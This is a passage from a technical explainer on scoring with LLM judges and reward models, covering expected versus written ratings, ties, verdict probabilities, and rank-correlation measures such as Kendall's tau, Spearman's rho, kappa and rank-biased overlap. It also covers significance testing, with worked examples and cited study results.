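Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the most likely rating with the expected rating, which is the average of the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities, for GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B. They used 2,985 pairs from RewardBench and 1,132 from MT-Bench on which the human annotators were unanimous. The judges rated answers from 1 to 9, and a tie earned half a point. Across all prompt formats, the expected rating was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the judges rated one answer at a time without written reasoning, using the expected rating raised RewardBench accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama.

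Most of this gain comes from breaking ties. Llama's most likely ratings tied in 35% of the RewardBench pairs, and the expected ratings picked the right answer in 69% of those. Since a tie counts as half correct, breaking them adds about 0.35 × (69 − 50) = 6.7 points, nearly all of the 7.1-point gain. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 3.7 of 4.0 points. When the written ratings of two answers differ, the expected ratings are about as accurate as the written ones.

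Girrbach and colleagues found even more ties. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B rated the answer that GPT-4 preferred strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so 42.5% of pairs tied. For InternLM2.5 20B the figures were 16.9% and 85.9%, so 69% tied. If a tie counts as half correct, Llama's accuracy is 71% and InternLM's is 51%, little better than guessing. A ten-point scale reduced Llama's ties to 27% of pairs.

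Girrbach and colleagues then compared written ratings from 1 to 10, expected ratings and the probability of "yes". The table gives the average accuracy of each score on ten benchmarks of answer pairs, with ties between written ratings broken at random. It also gives Spearman's rho between each score and GPT-5-Mini's rankings of 22 models' responses to each of 1,000 prompts.

| Judge | Accuracy: written | Accuracy: expected | Accuracy: P(yes) | Rho: written | Rho: expected | Rho: P(yes) |
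|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.40 | −0.15 | 0.41 |

For the first three judges, the expected rating does better than the written rating on both measures. The probability of "yes" does about as well as the written rating, even though its scale is much finer. But it comes from a different question, so its columns do not isolate the effect of reading probabilities.

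The expected rating fails for Qwen3 14B, which Girrbach and colleagues attribute to badly calibrated probabilities. Tokenisation is another possible cause. Qwen models split numbers into single digits, so "10" begins with the same token as "1". A method that uses only the first token may therefore count the highest rating as the lowest, which would fit the negative correlation.

The expected rating also has less of an advantage when the task is to predict a rating rather than choose between answers. Girrbach and colleagues compared the scores with reference ratings from people and GPT-4 on several benchmarks. With Phi-4, the average correlation was 0.59 for both written and expected ratings. With Llama, it was 0.61 for written ratings and 0.60 for expected ones. A difference of a few tenths of a point can break a tie between two answers, but it has little effect on a correlation over hundreds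 of widely spread ratings.

Liu and colleagues tested 30 combinations of dataset and judge and confirmed the general pattern that the expected rating agrees better with human labels than the most likely rating does. This held in most of the runs that gave usable correlations. They also tried five rating scales, from 1–3 to 1–100, and each was the best in at least one combination, so no single scale is a safe default.

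### Consistency in TrustJudge

TrustJudge measures whether a judge's ratings agree with its own comparisons. A conflict occurs when a judge rates one answer higher but does not pick it in a direct comparison, or rates two answers equally but picks one. It uses pairs of responses to questions from MT-Bench and ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests.

With written ratings on a five-point scale, Llama-3.1-70B had conflicts in 23.3% of pairs. Using normalised expected ratings on the same scale reduced this to 17.1%. The reduction was smaller for GPT-4o, from 28.0% to 25.5%, and negligible for GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 24.4% to 24.0%. Part of the reduction is automatic, because equal ratings count as a conflict whenever the judge prefers one answer, and expected ratings are rarely equal.

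For comparisons, *TrustJudge* reports how often the verdicts on a set of five answers contradict one another, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Adding the probabilities from both orders reduced this rate from 15.2% to 4.4% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 54.7% to 17.8% for Llama-3.2-3B. Accuracy, measured as the share of comparisons that matched the human-reviewed labels, improved less, from 80.4% to 81.6% for the 70B model and from 72.1% to 78.9% for the 3B model.

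### Yes or No in writing and as a probability

With only two possible verdicts, ties are even more common. Gulati and Wunder had three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters judge solutions to mathematics problems from the GSM8K and MATH datasets. They measured AUROC, which is how often a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5.

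| Judge | GSM8K: verdict | GSM8K: P(Yes) | MATH: verdict | MATH: P(Yes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.703 | 0.848 | 0.602 | 0.822 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.582 | 0.873 | 0.614 | 0.848 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.545 | 0.697 | 0.522 | 0.696 |

Both columns for each dataset come from the same prompt and the same probabilities, so any difference between them comes from how the probabilities are read. On GSM8K, Qwen's verdicts are barely informative, while its probabilities are the best in the table. This suggests that the probabilities for most solutions, correct or wrong, fall on the same side of 50%, so the solutions get the same verdict.

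Xie and colleagues compared written and forced-choice verdicts from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The models judged whether answers met individual criteria, and GPT-4o supplied the reference labels. A person who audited 600 decisions agreed with GPT-4o on 90.9%, weighted by the importance of the criteria. The table gives weighted accuracy for PointRubric and macro-F1 for the science dataset, RaR-Science-Static. Macro-F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to performance on satisfied and unsatisfied criteria.

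| Judge | PointRubric: written | PointRubric: forced choice | Science: written | Science: forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.370 | 0.582 | 0.413 | 0.433 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.518 | 0.766 | 0.443 | 0.449 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.790 | 0.893 | 0.496 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.888 | 0.907 | 0.609 | 0.756 |

Forced choice is better in every row. A finer scale can't explain this, because Xie and colleagues converted the log-odds back to Yes or No, using zero as the threshold. If a model must begin its reply with "Yes" or "No" and always gives its most likely token, the same prompt would produce identical verdicts either way. The gaps must therefore come from unreadable replies, which Xie and colleagues counted as invalid, or from differences in how they prompted and sampled. In a further test of the 1.7B model on science answers, 95% of written verdicts were readable. The forced-choice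 prompt also stops just before the answer token, so the model can't write a preamble.

Fine-tuning can move written verdicts ahead of forced choice. Xie and colleagues trained the models to write GPT-4o's verdicts for a complete rubric. The 1.7B model's written verdicts then reached 0.902 on PointRubric, against 0.713 for forced choice, and 0.708 on the science questions, against 0.520. For the 4B and 8B models, forced choice remained ahead on both datasets.

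Neither method recovers everything the model has computed about an answer. Xie and colleagues also trained a small linear classifier, called a probe, on the 1.7B model's internal state. It scored 0.835 on the science questions, where both ways of reading the verdict scored about 0.45. The probe was trained on GPT-4o's labels, so some of its advantage may come from matching how GPT-4o grades.

### What written reasoning does to the probabilities

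If a judge's written reasoning ends with "so the answer is wrong", the verdict that follows is almost certainly "No", however uncertain the model was at the start. The probability that matters for ranking is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

P(Yes) = Σ P(reasoning) · P(Yes | reasoning).

The probability of Yes after one piece of reasoning is only one of the terms P(Yes | reasoning) in the average. Suppose that in eight cases out of nine the judge's reasoning places oganesson among the noble gases and leads to a 99% probability of Yes, and otherwise it leads to 1%. The average is 88%, or log-odds of 2.0 as in the running example, but a single sample gives log-odds of either 4.6 or −4.6. If every piece of reasoning about xenon leads to 99%, the two answers tie eight times out of nine. Averaging over several samples recovers the difference but requires generating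 the reasoning several times.

Wang, Zhang and Choi tested this effect by asking judges for a brief explanation before the verdict. They measured the spread of the verdict probabilities by standard deviation, on a rating scale rescaled to 0–1. On RewardBench, the explanation reduced the spread from 0.103 to 0.039 for GPT-4o and from 0.101 to 0.060 for Llama-3.1-8B when the judges rated one answer at a time. When GPT-4o only had to name the better answer, the spread fell from 0.065 to 0.002, so the probabilities added almost no information to the written choice.

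Explanations also removed some ranking information. On RewardBench, they reduced the expected rating's advantage over the most likely rating from 4.0 to 2.3 points for GPT-4o and from 7.1 to 3.1 points for Llama. Llama's accuracy with expected ratings fell from 79.3% to 72.7%. For prompts that asked for ratings of one or two answers, expected ratings gave better results without the explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons.

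Reasoning helped the small judges when they had to name the better of two answers. Llama's written choices were right 68.9% of the time with an explanation and 58.9% without, in line with the gain Mahan and colleagues found for the same model. Comparing two answers seems hard enough for a small model that the benefit of reasoning outweighs the lost spread. The explanations were brief, so this result may not hold for newer judges that reason at length. *TrustJudge* includes one judge distilled from a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which had conflicts in 58.8% of pairs, against 29.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. But its weights also differ, and Wang, Song and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics damaged its ability to judge.

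Probabilities can fall near 0 or 1 even without written reasoning. Girrbach and colleagues asked for only "yes" or "no", and most of the probabilities were still close to one end. Such extreme probabilities can still preserve the ranking. In Gulati and Wunder's experiments, between 68% and 96% of the scores were within 0.02 of 0 or 1, yet exact ties were fairly rare. Among 1,319 GSM8K solutions judged by Gemma 3, the largest group with identical scores had 64. Probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.99999 look the same after rounding, but their log-odds are 9.2 and 11.5. If the developer stores enough digits, a rank-based comparison can still use the difference, although a difference that small may be mostly noise.

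Scores bunched at one end cause more harm when a developer uses their values as rewards. Xie and colleagues used their probes as judges to train a model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares the rewards of several answers to the same question. The 8B probe agreed better with GPT-4o on fixed answers than the 1.7B probe did. But in eight sampled groups of four answers from training, the 8B probe's rewards were nearly constant within each group, which gave GRPO little to learn from. The model trained with the 8B probe scored 0.506 on the science rubrics, while the one trained with the 1.7B probe scored 0.643.

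## How is agreement between two rankings measured?

Researchers usually measure agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau or Spearman's rho. Both equal 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The same two sets of scores can agree closely or hardly at all depending on the measure, how it treats ties, and whether the researcher compares answers to one question, answers to many questions or averages for whole systems.

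### Counting pairs

The noble-gas example gives these rankings.

| Answer | Rank by response likelihood | Rank by verdict log-odds | Written rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| helium | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| argon | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| xenon | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| oxygen | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| sodium | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| oganesson | 6 | 4 | 8 |

Kendall's tau compares the rankings one pair of answers at a time. A pair is concordant if both scores put the same answer higher, and discordant if they put different answers higher. For n answers without ties,

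tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Six answers make 15 pairs. Response likelihood and verdict log-odds order three of them differently: helium against argon, oganesson against oxygen, and oganesson against sodium. They agree on the other 12, so tau is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.60.

Pairwise agreement is the share of concordant pairs, here 12 out of 15, or 80%. Without ties, tau is twice the pairwise agreement minus one, so a tau of zero means 50% agreement. The accuracy that preference benchmarks report is also a pairwise agreement between a model's scores and the labels.

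Both measures give every pair the same weight. But swapping helium and argon does no harm, since both are correct, while ranking oxygen above oganesson puts a wrong answer above a right one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with 102 questions that have several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model's score on these questions depends partly on whether it ranks every right answer above every wrong one, and partly on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. In the noble-gas example, verdict log-odds pass both tests, with a gap of 5.0 and a spread of 3.5. Response likelihood fails both because it ranks oganesson last.

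### Ranks and raw values

Pearson's r uses the scores themselves instead of their order. It measures how closely the points (a, b) lie to a straight line:

r = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(b − b̄)²),

where ā and b̄ are the averages. For response likelihood and verdict log-odds, r is 0.52. It rises to 0.68 if we convert the log-probabilities back to probabilities, although the model and its answers are the same. A single extreme value can also dominate it. If oganesson's log-probability were −20 instead of −9, r would fall to 0.20.

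Spearman's rho is Pearson's r computed on the ranks. Without ties it simplifies to

rho = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an answer's two ranks. The squared differences in the table add up to 8, so rho is 1 − 48/210 = 0.77. Because rho squares the differences, one answer that moves a long way counts for more than several that move one place. Oganesson, which moves two places, accounts for half of the total.

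Tau and rho stay the same when log-probabilities are converted to probabilities, or when oganesson's log-probability falls to −20. This makes them suitable for comparing response likelihood with a prompted judgement, which have no common unit. But they ignore the size of the gaps between scores, so a difference of 0.01 between two answers counts as much as a difference of 10, even if the smaller one is only numerical noise. Rho also tends to be larger than tau for the same data, so a rho of 0.77 in one experiment is not evidence of closer agreement than a tau of 0.60 in another.

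None of these correlations measures whether two judges give the same scores. If one judge rates every answer two points higher than another, all three correlations are still 1.

### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa compares categories, such as Yes and No, and corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

To compute the chance agreement, one assumes that each judge keeps its own proportions of Yes and No but gives its verdicts at random.

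Response likelihood has no natural threshold between Yes and No, so a researcher has to choose one. Suppose we accept the four most likely noble-gas answers, to match the four with positive log-odds. The two methods then agree on helium, argon, xenon and sodium, which is four of the six answers (67%). Chance agreement is (4/6)² + (2/6)² = 56%, so kappa is only 0.25. Kappa doesn't depend on how far an answer lies from the threshold. When the categories are ratings, unweighted kappa also counts 9 against 10 as the same disagreement as 2 against 10, though weighted versions exist.

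Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it can be low even when two judges usually agree. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B to compare responses from six models with reference responses from HH-RLHF, a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. The judges agreed on 90% of 1,180 comparisons, but kappa was only 0.35. Both preferred the model's response about nine times in ten, so they would have agreed about 85% of the time by chance. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports 95% agreement between human annotators and a kappa of 0.87, which implies chance agreement of only about 62%.

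Nguyen and colleagues also report a variant of kappa that fixes chance agreement at one half, which gives 0.80 for the HH-RLHF comparisons. With two categories, this variant equals twice the observed agreement minus one, the same formula that links tau to pairwise agreement. The low kappa still shows that the judges agreed much less reliably about which responses were the exceptions.

### Ties

Written ratings create ties, which the simple formula for tau does not cover. Response likelihood and the written ratings in the noble-gas table have 10 concordant pairs, 2 discordant pairs and 3 pairs that tie, because helium, argon and xenon all have a rating of 10. The usual remedy is tau-b. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, define it as

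tau-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂)),

where C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, T₁ counts the pairs that tie only in the first ranking, and T₂ those that tie only in the second. Here tau-b is 8/√(12 × 15), or about 0.60. That it matches the tau for log-odds is a coincidence. Rounding the judgements to whole ratings hid one disagreement, over helium and argon, and two agreements.

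A coarse rating with ties can't reach a tau-b of 1 against a score without ties. In the example, the verdict log-odds and written ratings never rank a pair in opposite orders, but three of the 15 pairs tie in the written ratings, so tau-b is 12/√(12 × 15) = 0.89. If an experiment finds that response likelihood agrees better with verdict probability than with written verdicts, part of the difference may come from rounding in the written verdicts.

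Pairwise agreement has no single convention for ties. Response likelihood agrees with the written ratings on 83% of pairs if we drop the ties, 77% if each tie counts as half an agreement, and 67% if each counts as a disagreement. Chen and colleagues' accuracy measure counts a judge's tie as correct only if the reference also has a tie.

Malik and colleagues found that how ties are scored matters for real judges. They asked language models to rate four answers to each question separately, from 1 to 10. Only one answer was correct. The judges often gave several answers the same rating. When the correct answer tied for first place, the researchers awarded half a point for a two-way tie, a third for a three-way tie and a quarter for a four-way tie. A judge that gave every answer a 7 would therefore score 25%, the same as guessing. They also tried showing the judge all four answers together and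 asking for the best, and reported whichever method worked better for each model.

Averaging several sampled ratings from a judge reduces ties but does not eliminate them. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) averaged ten sampled ratings per answer, and pairs of answers to the same prompt still tied 27% of the time with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 36% of the time with Claude Haiku 5.5. If a judge gives both answers a 3 in all ten samples, averaging can't separate them.

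If a judge gives every answer to a question the same rating, tau-b is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero. Researchers can drop such questions or count them as zero agreement. Dropping them makes a coarse judge look better, because it removes the questions on which the judge failed to rank any answers.

### Within one question or across all of them

A within-prompt correlation compares answers to the same question and then averages over questions, while a pooled correlation compares all question-answer pairs at once. The two can have opposite signs, as in this invented example of two questions with three answers each.

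| Question | Answer | Response likelihood | Verdict log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a noble gas | A | −1 | 1 |
| Name a noble gas | B | −2 | 0 |
| Name a noble gas | C | −3 | −1 |
| Explain why noble gases are unreactive | D | −11 | 5 |
| Explain why noble gases are unreactive | E | −12 | 4 |
| Explain why noble gases are unreactive | F | −13 | 3 |

Within each question, the two scores rank the answers identically, so the within-prompt tau is 1. Pooling adds nine pairs of answers to different questions. All nine are discordant because the explanations have lower summed log-probabilities, due to their length, but the judge is more confident that they are right. With 6 concordant and 9 discordant pairs, the pooled tau is −0.20. Pooled rho is −0.54 and pooled r is −0.85.

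Pooling answers across questions can also produce the opposite error. A model may give its answers high probabilities and endorse them when prompted on easy questions, but do neither on hard ones. The pooled correlation is then positive even if the two scores rank the answers to each question in unrelated or opposite orders.

Real scores vary a great deal between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated the share of score variance that lies between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. On the HelpSteer2 dataset, the share was between 0.34 and 0.64 for six reward models. For human ratings of the same answers it was −0.01, which is effectively zero, since this kind of estimate can be slightly negative. On the older HelpSteer dataset, the share was between 0.45 and 0.65 for eighteen scorers and 0.26 for human ratings. Most of the eighteen were ordinary reward models,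 but three were prompted judges scored by their expected rating. Response likelihood probably varies at least as much between prompts, because some prompts call for one word and others for a page.

Bradley–Terry training allows this because it does not fix the overall level of the scores for each prompt. A high within-prompt correlation therefore does not show that a score is useful for comparing answers to different questions.

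Some of the variation in scores between prompts reflects real differences in answer quality, however. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried removing this variation by subtracting the average score of separate reference answers to the same prompt. They then kept the best-scoring 30% of answers from the HelpSteer pool. Without the subtraction, the selected answers had an average human rating of between 3.20 and 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The subtraction lowered this average by between 0.07 and 0.33 points for the six reward models, although every within-prompt ranking stayed the same.

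They also trained otherwise identical models with and without information about each prompt's average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model without it ranked answers to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%), but the answers it selected from the whole pool had an average rating 0.118 points lower. These experiments measured only the quality of the selected answers. A preliminary test that fine-tuned a model on selections made with and without the subtraction found no difference.

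The right correlation therefore depends on how the scores will be used. A developer who picks the best of several answers to a question, or trains a model with GRPO, needs within-prompt agreement. Filtering a dataset with one cut-off for all questions also requires scores that are comparable across questions. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen et al.) uses the within-prompt method to test how well judges rank about seven responses to the same instruction. The best judge, Gemini-3-Pro, had an average tau-b of 0.609 when it checked each requirement separately. People scored 0.755, which is a more realistic target than a perfect 1.

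### Single answers and system averages

Researchers often use judges to compare systems, such as versions of a language model, by averaging the judges' scores over many questions. Two judges can disagree about many single answers and still produce nearly the same averages. In *TokenRatio*, for example, Llama 3 70B and Mistral-Large compared one model's responses with those of three rivals on the MT-Bench questions. They agreed on 70.6% of 480 comparisons, with a kappa of 0.49, but their win rates for the model against each rival, averaged over 160 comparisons, had a Pearson correlation of 0.99. Both judges were prompted, so the result is not direct evidence about response likelihood.

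Averaging has this effect because errors that vary from answer to answer tend to cancel. Suppose real differences between systems account for a tenth of the variance in each judge's scores, and the rest is noise that the judges do not share. The correlation between two judges' scores for single answers is then only 0.10. Averaging over 100 answers per system divides the noise variance by 100, which raises the correlation to 1/(1 + 9/100) = 0.92.

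The correlation of 0.99 is weaker evidence than it looks because it is calculated from only three data points. Two unrelated rankings of three items would match one time in six. The HH-RLHF comparisons had six systems and higher agreement on single items (90%), but the win rates were less correlated (r = 0.81, rho = 0.71). Those systems had similar win rates, between 86% and 98%. With about 197 comparisons per system, chance typically moves a win rate of 90% by about two percentage points, enough to reorder several of the systems. A system-level correlation therefore depends heavily on how different the chosen systems are.

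Averaging also does not remove errors that are always in the same direction. If one system writes longer answers, its summed log-probability will be lower on almost every question, and averaging over a thousand questions will estimate that bias more precisely without reducing it. Even a perfect correlation between system averages would not justify using one score in place of the other to choose between two answers.

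In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) measured agreement with people on both single votes and rankings of models. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, uses 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They computed each reward model's accuracy on single votes, excluding ties. They also used each reward model to rank the 20 language models that wrote the answers, and compared this ranking with the human one using Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho.

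### The top of the ranking

Best-of-n selection keeps only the highest-scoring of n sampled answers, so the order of the rest does not matter. But tau and rho give the bottom of the ranking as much weight as the top.

An experiment in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) shows how large this problem can become. Ten reward models scored every possible one-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma 2. One small Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to words like "LOVE", "felicity" and "wonder", but the vocabularies also contain fragments of code, variations of whitespace and control tokens. A ranking of 128,000 tokens has about 8.2 billion pairs, so reversing the top 100 would change tau by only about one millionth.

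Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top. At each depth d, it takes the share of items that the two top-d lists have in common, A_d, and combines these shares as

RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) · A_d.

The parameter p lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller value puts more weight on the first few places. Scores range from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical rankings. The measure also works for lists that contain different items, which helps when two models have different vocabularies.

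In the noble-gas example, the top-1 lists for response likelihood and verdict log-odds have no overlap, since one starts with helium and the other with argon. The top-2 and top-3 lists contain the same answers, the top-4 lists share three of four, and the top-5 lists share four of five. If we count full overlap from the sixth place on, rank-biased overlap (RBO) is 0.48 for p = 0.5 and 0.87 for p = 0.9, so p needs to be reported with it. The low value at p = 0.5 comes mainly from the harmless swap of helium and argon, so giving more weight to the top ranks does not solve the problem of equally good answers.

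Christian and colleagues also ranked words by their log-probabilities under fine-tuned language models for the same question, and found common words like "The" and "A" near the top. These are likely first words of a longer reply but poor one-word answers. Response likelihood and a reward score can therefore disagree most at the top of the ranking, where best-of-n selection is most sensitive, though Christian and colleagues note that a different prompt might have given more comparable results.

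When correct answers are known, one can measure the quality of the selected answer instead of computing a rank correlation. Frick and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each question in benchmarks with automatically checkable answers, and plotted how often the response a reward model scored highest was correct as the number of candidates grew from 1 to 32. On programming tasks, the curves for many reward models eventually fell, which a single correlation over all the responses would not show. They fell because a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the reward model scores too highly.

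### Which measures predict results after training?

Developers most want to know whether a reward model will produce a good language model. In 2024, Frick and colleagues tested this by training language models with different reward models and having Chatbot Arena users vote on the results. Among the top reward models, those with higher accuracy on the original RewardBench, which measures agreement on preference pairs, tended to produce language models that did worse in the vote.

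Malik and colleagues ran a larger test the following year. Across 113 reward models, the RewardBench 2 score had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 selection. The score was only a rough guide to the results when they used 17 reward models to train a language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with the reinforcement learning method PPO. Nine reward models built from Tulu models and trained on suitable prompts scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark, but the language models they produced were almost equally good, averaging 59.5 to 60.7 on nine tasks. Three reward models built from Llama 8B Instruct scored higher on the benchmark, at 69.5 to 72.6, but produced worse language models, which averaged 54.5 to 56.4, compared with 54.1 for the starting model.

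The conclusion from these 17 runs depends on which correlation is used. Calculated from the published scores, Pearson's r between RewardBench 2 and the PPO results is 0.72, while tau-b is −0.12. One very bad reward model, with a benchmark score of 6.1 and a PPO result of 38.0, accounts for most of the difference. Without it, r falls to 0.21. The benchmark can identify a very bad reward model but does not correctly rank the usable ones. For best-of-16 selection with the same 17 reward models, tau-b is 0.66, so the poor ranking is specific to training. The human-preference accuracy from Preference Proxy Evaluations ranks the PPO results only slightly better, with a tau-b of 0.14.

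Wen and colleagues tested whether ranking several responses predicts best-of-8 selection better than picking a single winner does. They used 15 judges and 300 new instructions, and used Somers' D, a relative of tau that penalises ties in only one ranking, to measure the relationship. Their own benchmark, which scores whole rankings, predicted the results better than existing benchmarks. But it also differs from them in its instructions and human labels, and the annotators judged the selected responses with the same kind of checklist that the benchmark uses. Its advantage may therefore come from the data as much as from the measure.

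## When is a rank correlation more than chance?

In a significance test for a rank correlation, the p-value is the probability that two unrelated rankings would agree at least as closely as the observed ones. A small p-value is evidence that two scores are related, but it does not show how closely they agree, because even a very weak correlation gives a small p-value when there are enough answers.

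### An exact test on six answers

In the noble-gas example, response likelihood and verdict log-odds disagree on three of the 15 pairs, so tau is 0.60. If the two scores were unrelated, all 720 possible orderings of the six answers by log-odds would be equally likely. A permutation test counts how many of these orderings agree with the response-likelihood ranking at least as well as the actual one does.

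| Discordant pairs | Tau | Orderings | Share with this many or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 5 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 14 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 29 | 0.068 |

The counts come from *Triangle of Mahonian numbers T(n,k)* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). They add up to 49, so the one-sided p-value is 49/720, or 0.068. A two-sided test also counts the 49 orderings that disagree equally strongly, which gives 0.136. Both values are above the usual 0.05 threshold.

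With six answers, a two-sided test can detect only near-perfect agreement, with at most one discordant pair, so this result does not show that the scores are unrelated. With four answers, even identical rankings have a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083. Studies that sample only a few answers per question therefore have to combine evidence from many questions.

### Small p-values from weak agreement

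For larger samples, researchers usually divide tau by its typical size under chance:

z = tau / √(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))).

Testing a correlation against zero does not measure its strength, as Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) point out in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods*. If two scores for 2,000 independent items have a tau of 0.05, z is about 3.35 and the two-sided p-value is below 0.001, although the scores agree on the order of only 52.5% of pairs. In the noble-gas example, the two scores agree on the order of 80% of pairs, but the p-value is 0.136.

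Researchers still mistake a small p-value for strong agreement. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, had DeepSeek V4 Flash grade answers from language models whose stored facts they had edited, and compared its grades with human grades on 100 answers. Spearman's rho was 0.855 for factuality and 0.753 for fluency, and the larger of the two p-values was 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹. Because the p-values were "far below 0.001", they concluded that the judge was highly consistent with people. But with 100 answers, a correlation of about 0.33 would also have a p-value below 0.001. The judge did agree well with people, as the size of the correlations shows. A confidence interval would have been more informative than the p-value. For fluency, the standard approximation (the Fisher transformation) gives a 95% interval of 0.64 to 0.84.

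Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) interpreted their correlations more carefully in *One Bias After Another*. They compared the scores of five ordinary reward models with relative response likelihood, which is the probability one language model assigns to a response relative to the median of nine others. Across 4,800 responses, the correlations were statistically significant but averaged only about 0.1 in absolute size. By squaring rho, which gives a rough estimate of shared variance, they estimated that relative likelihood accounted for about 1% of the variance in reward ranks on average, and 4–16% for some individual language models.

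### Answers that share a question

The formula for z assumes that the items are independent, but answers to the same question are not. Suppose the 2,000 items are 20 answers to each of 100 questions, and half of the variance in each score lies between questions, as is typical of the reward models tested in *Poolwise*. An unusually easy question can then raise 20 scores at once. This makes pooled correlations under chance typically more than twice as large, so z falls from 3.35 to about 1.4 and is no longer significant.

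A permutation test can allow for this by shuffling scores only among answers to the same question. In the earlier example of two questions with three answers each, response likelihood and verdict log-odds ranked the answers identically within each question, but the pooled tau was −0.20. Each question's answers can be ordered in six ways, which gives 36 combinations, and only one of these makes the two rankings agree on both questions. The one-sided p-value is therefore 1/36, or 0.028. If we instead shuffle all six scores together and use the pooled tau, the p-value is 0.77.

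Real datasets have too many combinations to list, so researchers use a random sample of shuffles, often 10,000. Preference pairs are simpler because each question has only two answers, so shuffling a pair amounts to a coin toss. Agreement on 60 of 100 pairs then has a one-sided p-value of 0.028.

Researchers can use a cluster bootstrap to get a confidence interval for the correlation. They draw questions at random with replacement until they have as many as in the original dataset, keeping all the answers to each question together, and then recompute the correlation. They repeat this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

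If the same few systems answered all the questions and the conclusion is meant to apply to other systems, both questions and systems should be resampled. Deutsch and colleagues tested this with summaries written by 16 to 58 systems. They used half of the systems and half of the source texts to compute a 95% interval for the correlation between an automatic score and human ratings, then checked whether the interval contained the correlation in the other half of the data. For correlations computed within each source text, it did 62–73% of the time when they resampled only the texts, and 88–93% when they resampled both texts and systems.

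They treated 95% as the target, which is too strict because a correct 95% interval for the true correlation would contain a second, equally noisy estimate only about 83% of the time. Intervals made by resampling only the texts contain the second estimate even less often than that.

Intervals that allow for both sources of uncertainty can be very wide. In one comparison of 16 systems, tau was computed between the systems' average human scores and their average scores on ROUGE-2, a widely used measure of word overlap. The interval ran from −0.09 to 0.84, so ROUGE-2 might rank fewer than a tenth of system pairs incorrectly, or more than half.

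Related language models are not independent, so agreement in three Llama models and three Qwen models is weaker evidence than agreement in six unrelated models. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) resamples participants and scenes, and also resamples 11 whole model families when it compares results across generative models.

### Testing many correlations

Five models, four datasets and three prompt wordings give 60 correlations. Even if none of the scores were related, about three of them would have a p-value below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction, which Deutsch and colleagues use, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 60 tests, the threshold becomes 0.0008.

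García‐Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, argues that researchers do not need to correct for multiple testing when each test supports only its own claim. This is reasonable if a study reports all 60 results and draws no conclusion from the set. But a study needs a correction if it highlights the best of the 60 results or claims that at least one model shows agreement.

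### Which score tracks a third ranking better?

A study may also ask whether response likelihood or verdict log-odds correlates better with human ratings. This requires a direct test of the difference between the two correlations. Researchers often compare the two p-values instead, or check which correlation is significant, but García‐Pérez shows why this fails. With 120 observations, a correlation of 0.180 is significant and one of 0.179 is not, but this is no evidence that they differ. He also reanalysed a study of programming grades and the ratio of two finger lengths in 73 students. The correlation was significant for the right hand (−0.22) but not for the left (−0.13), yet a direct test of the difference gave a p-value of 0.46.

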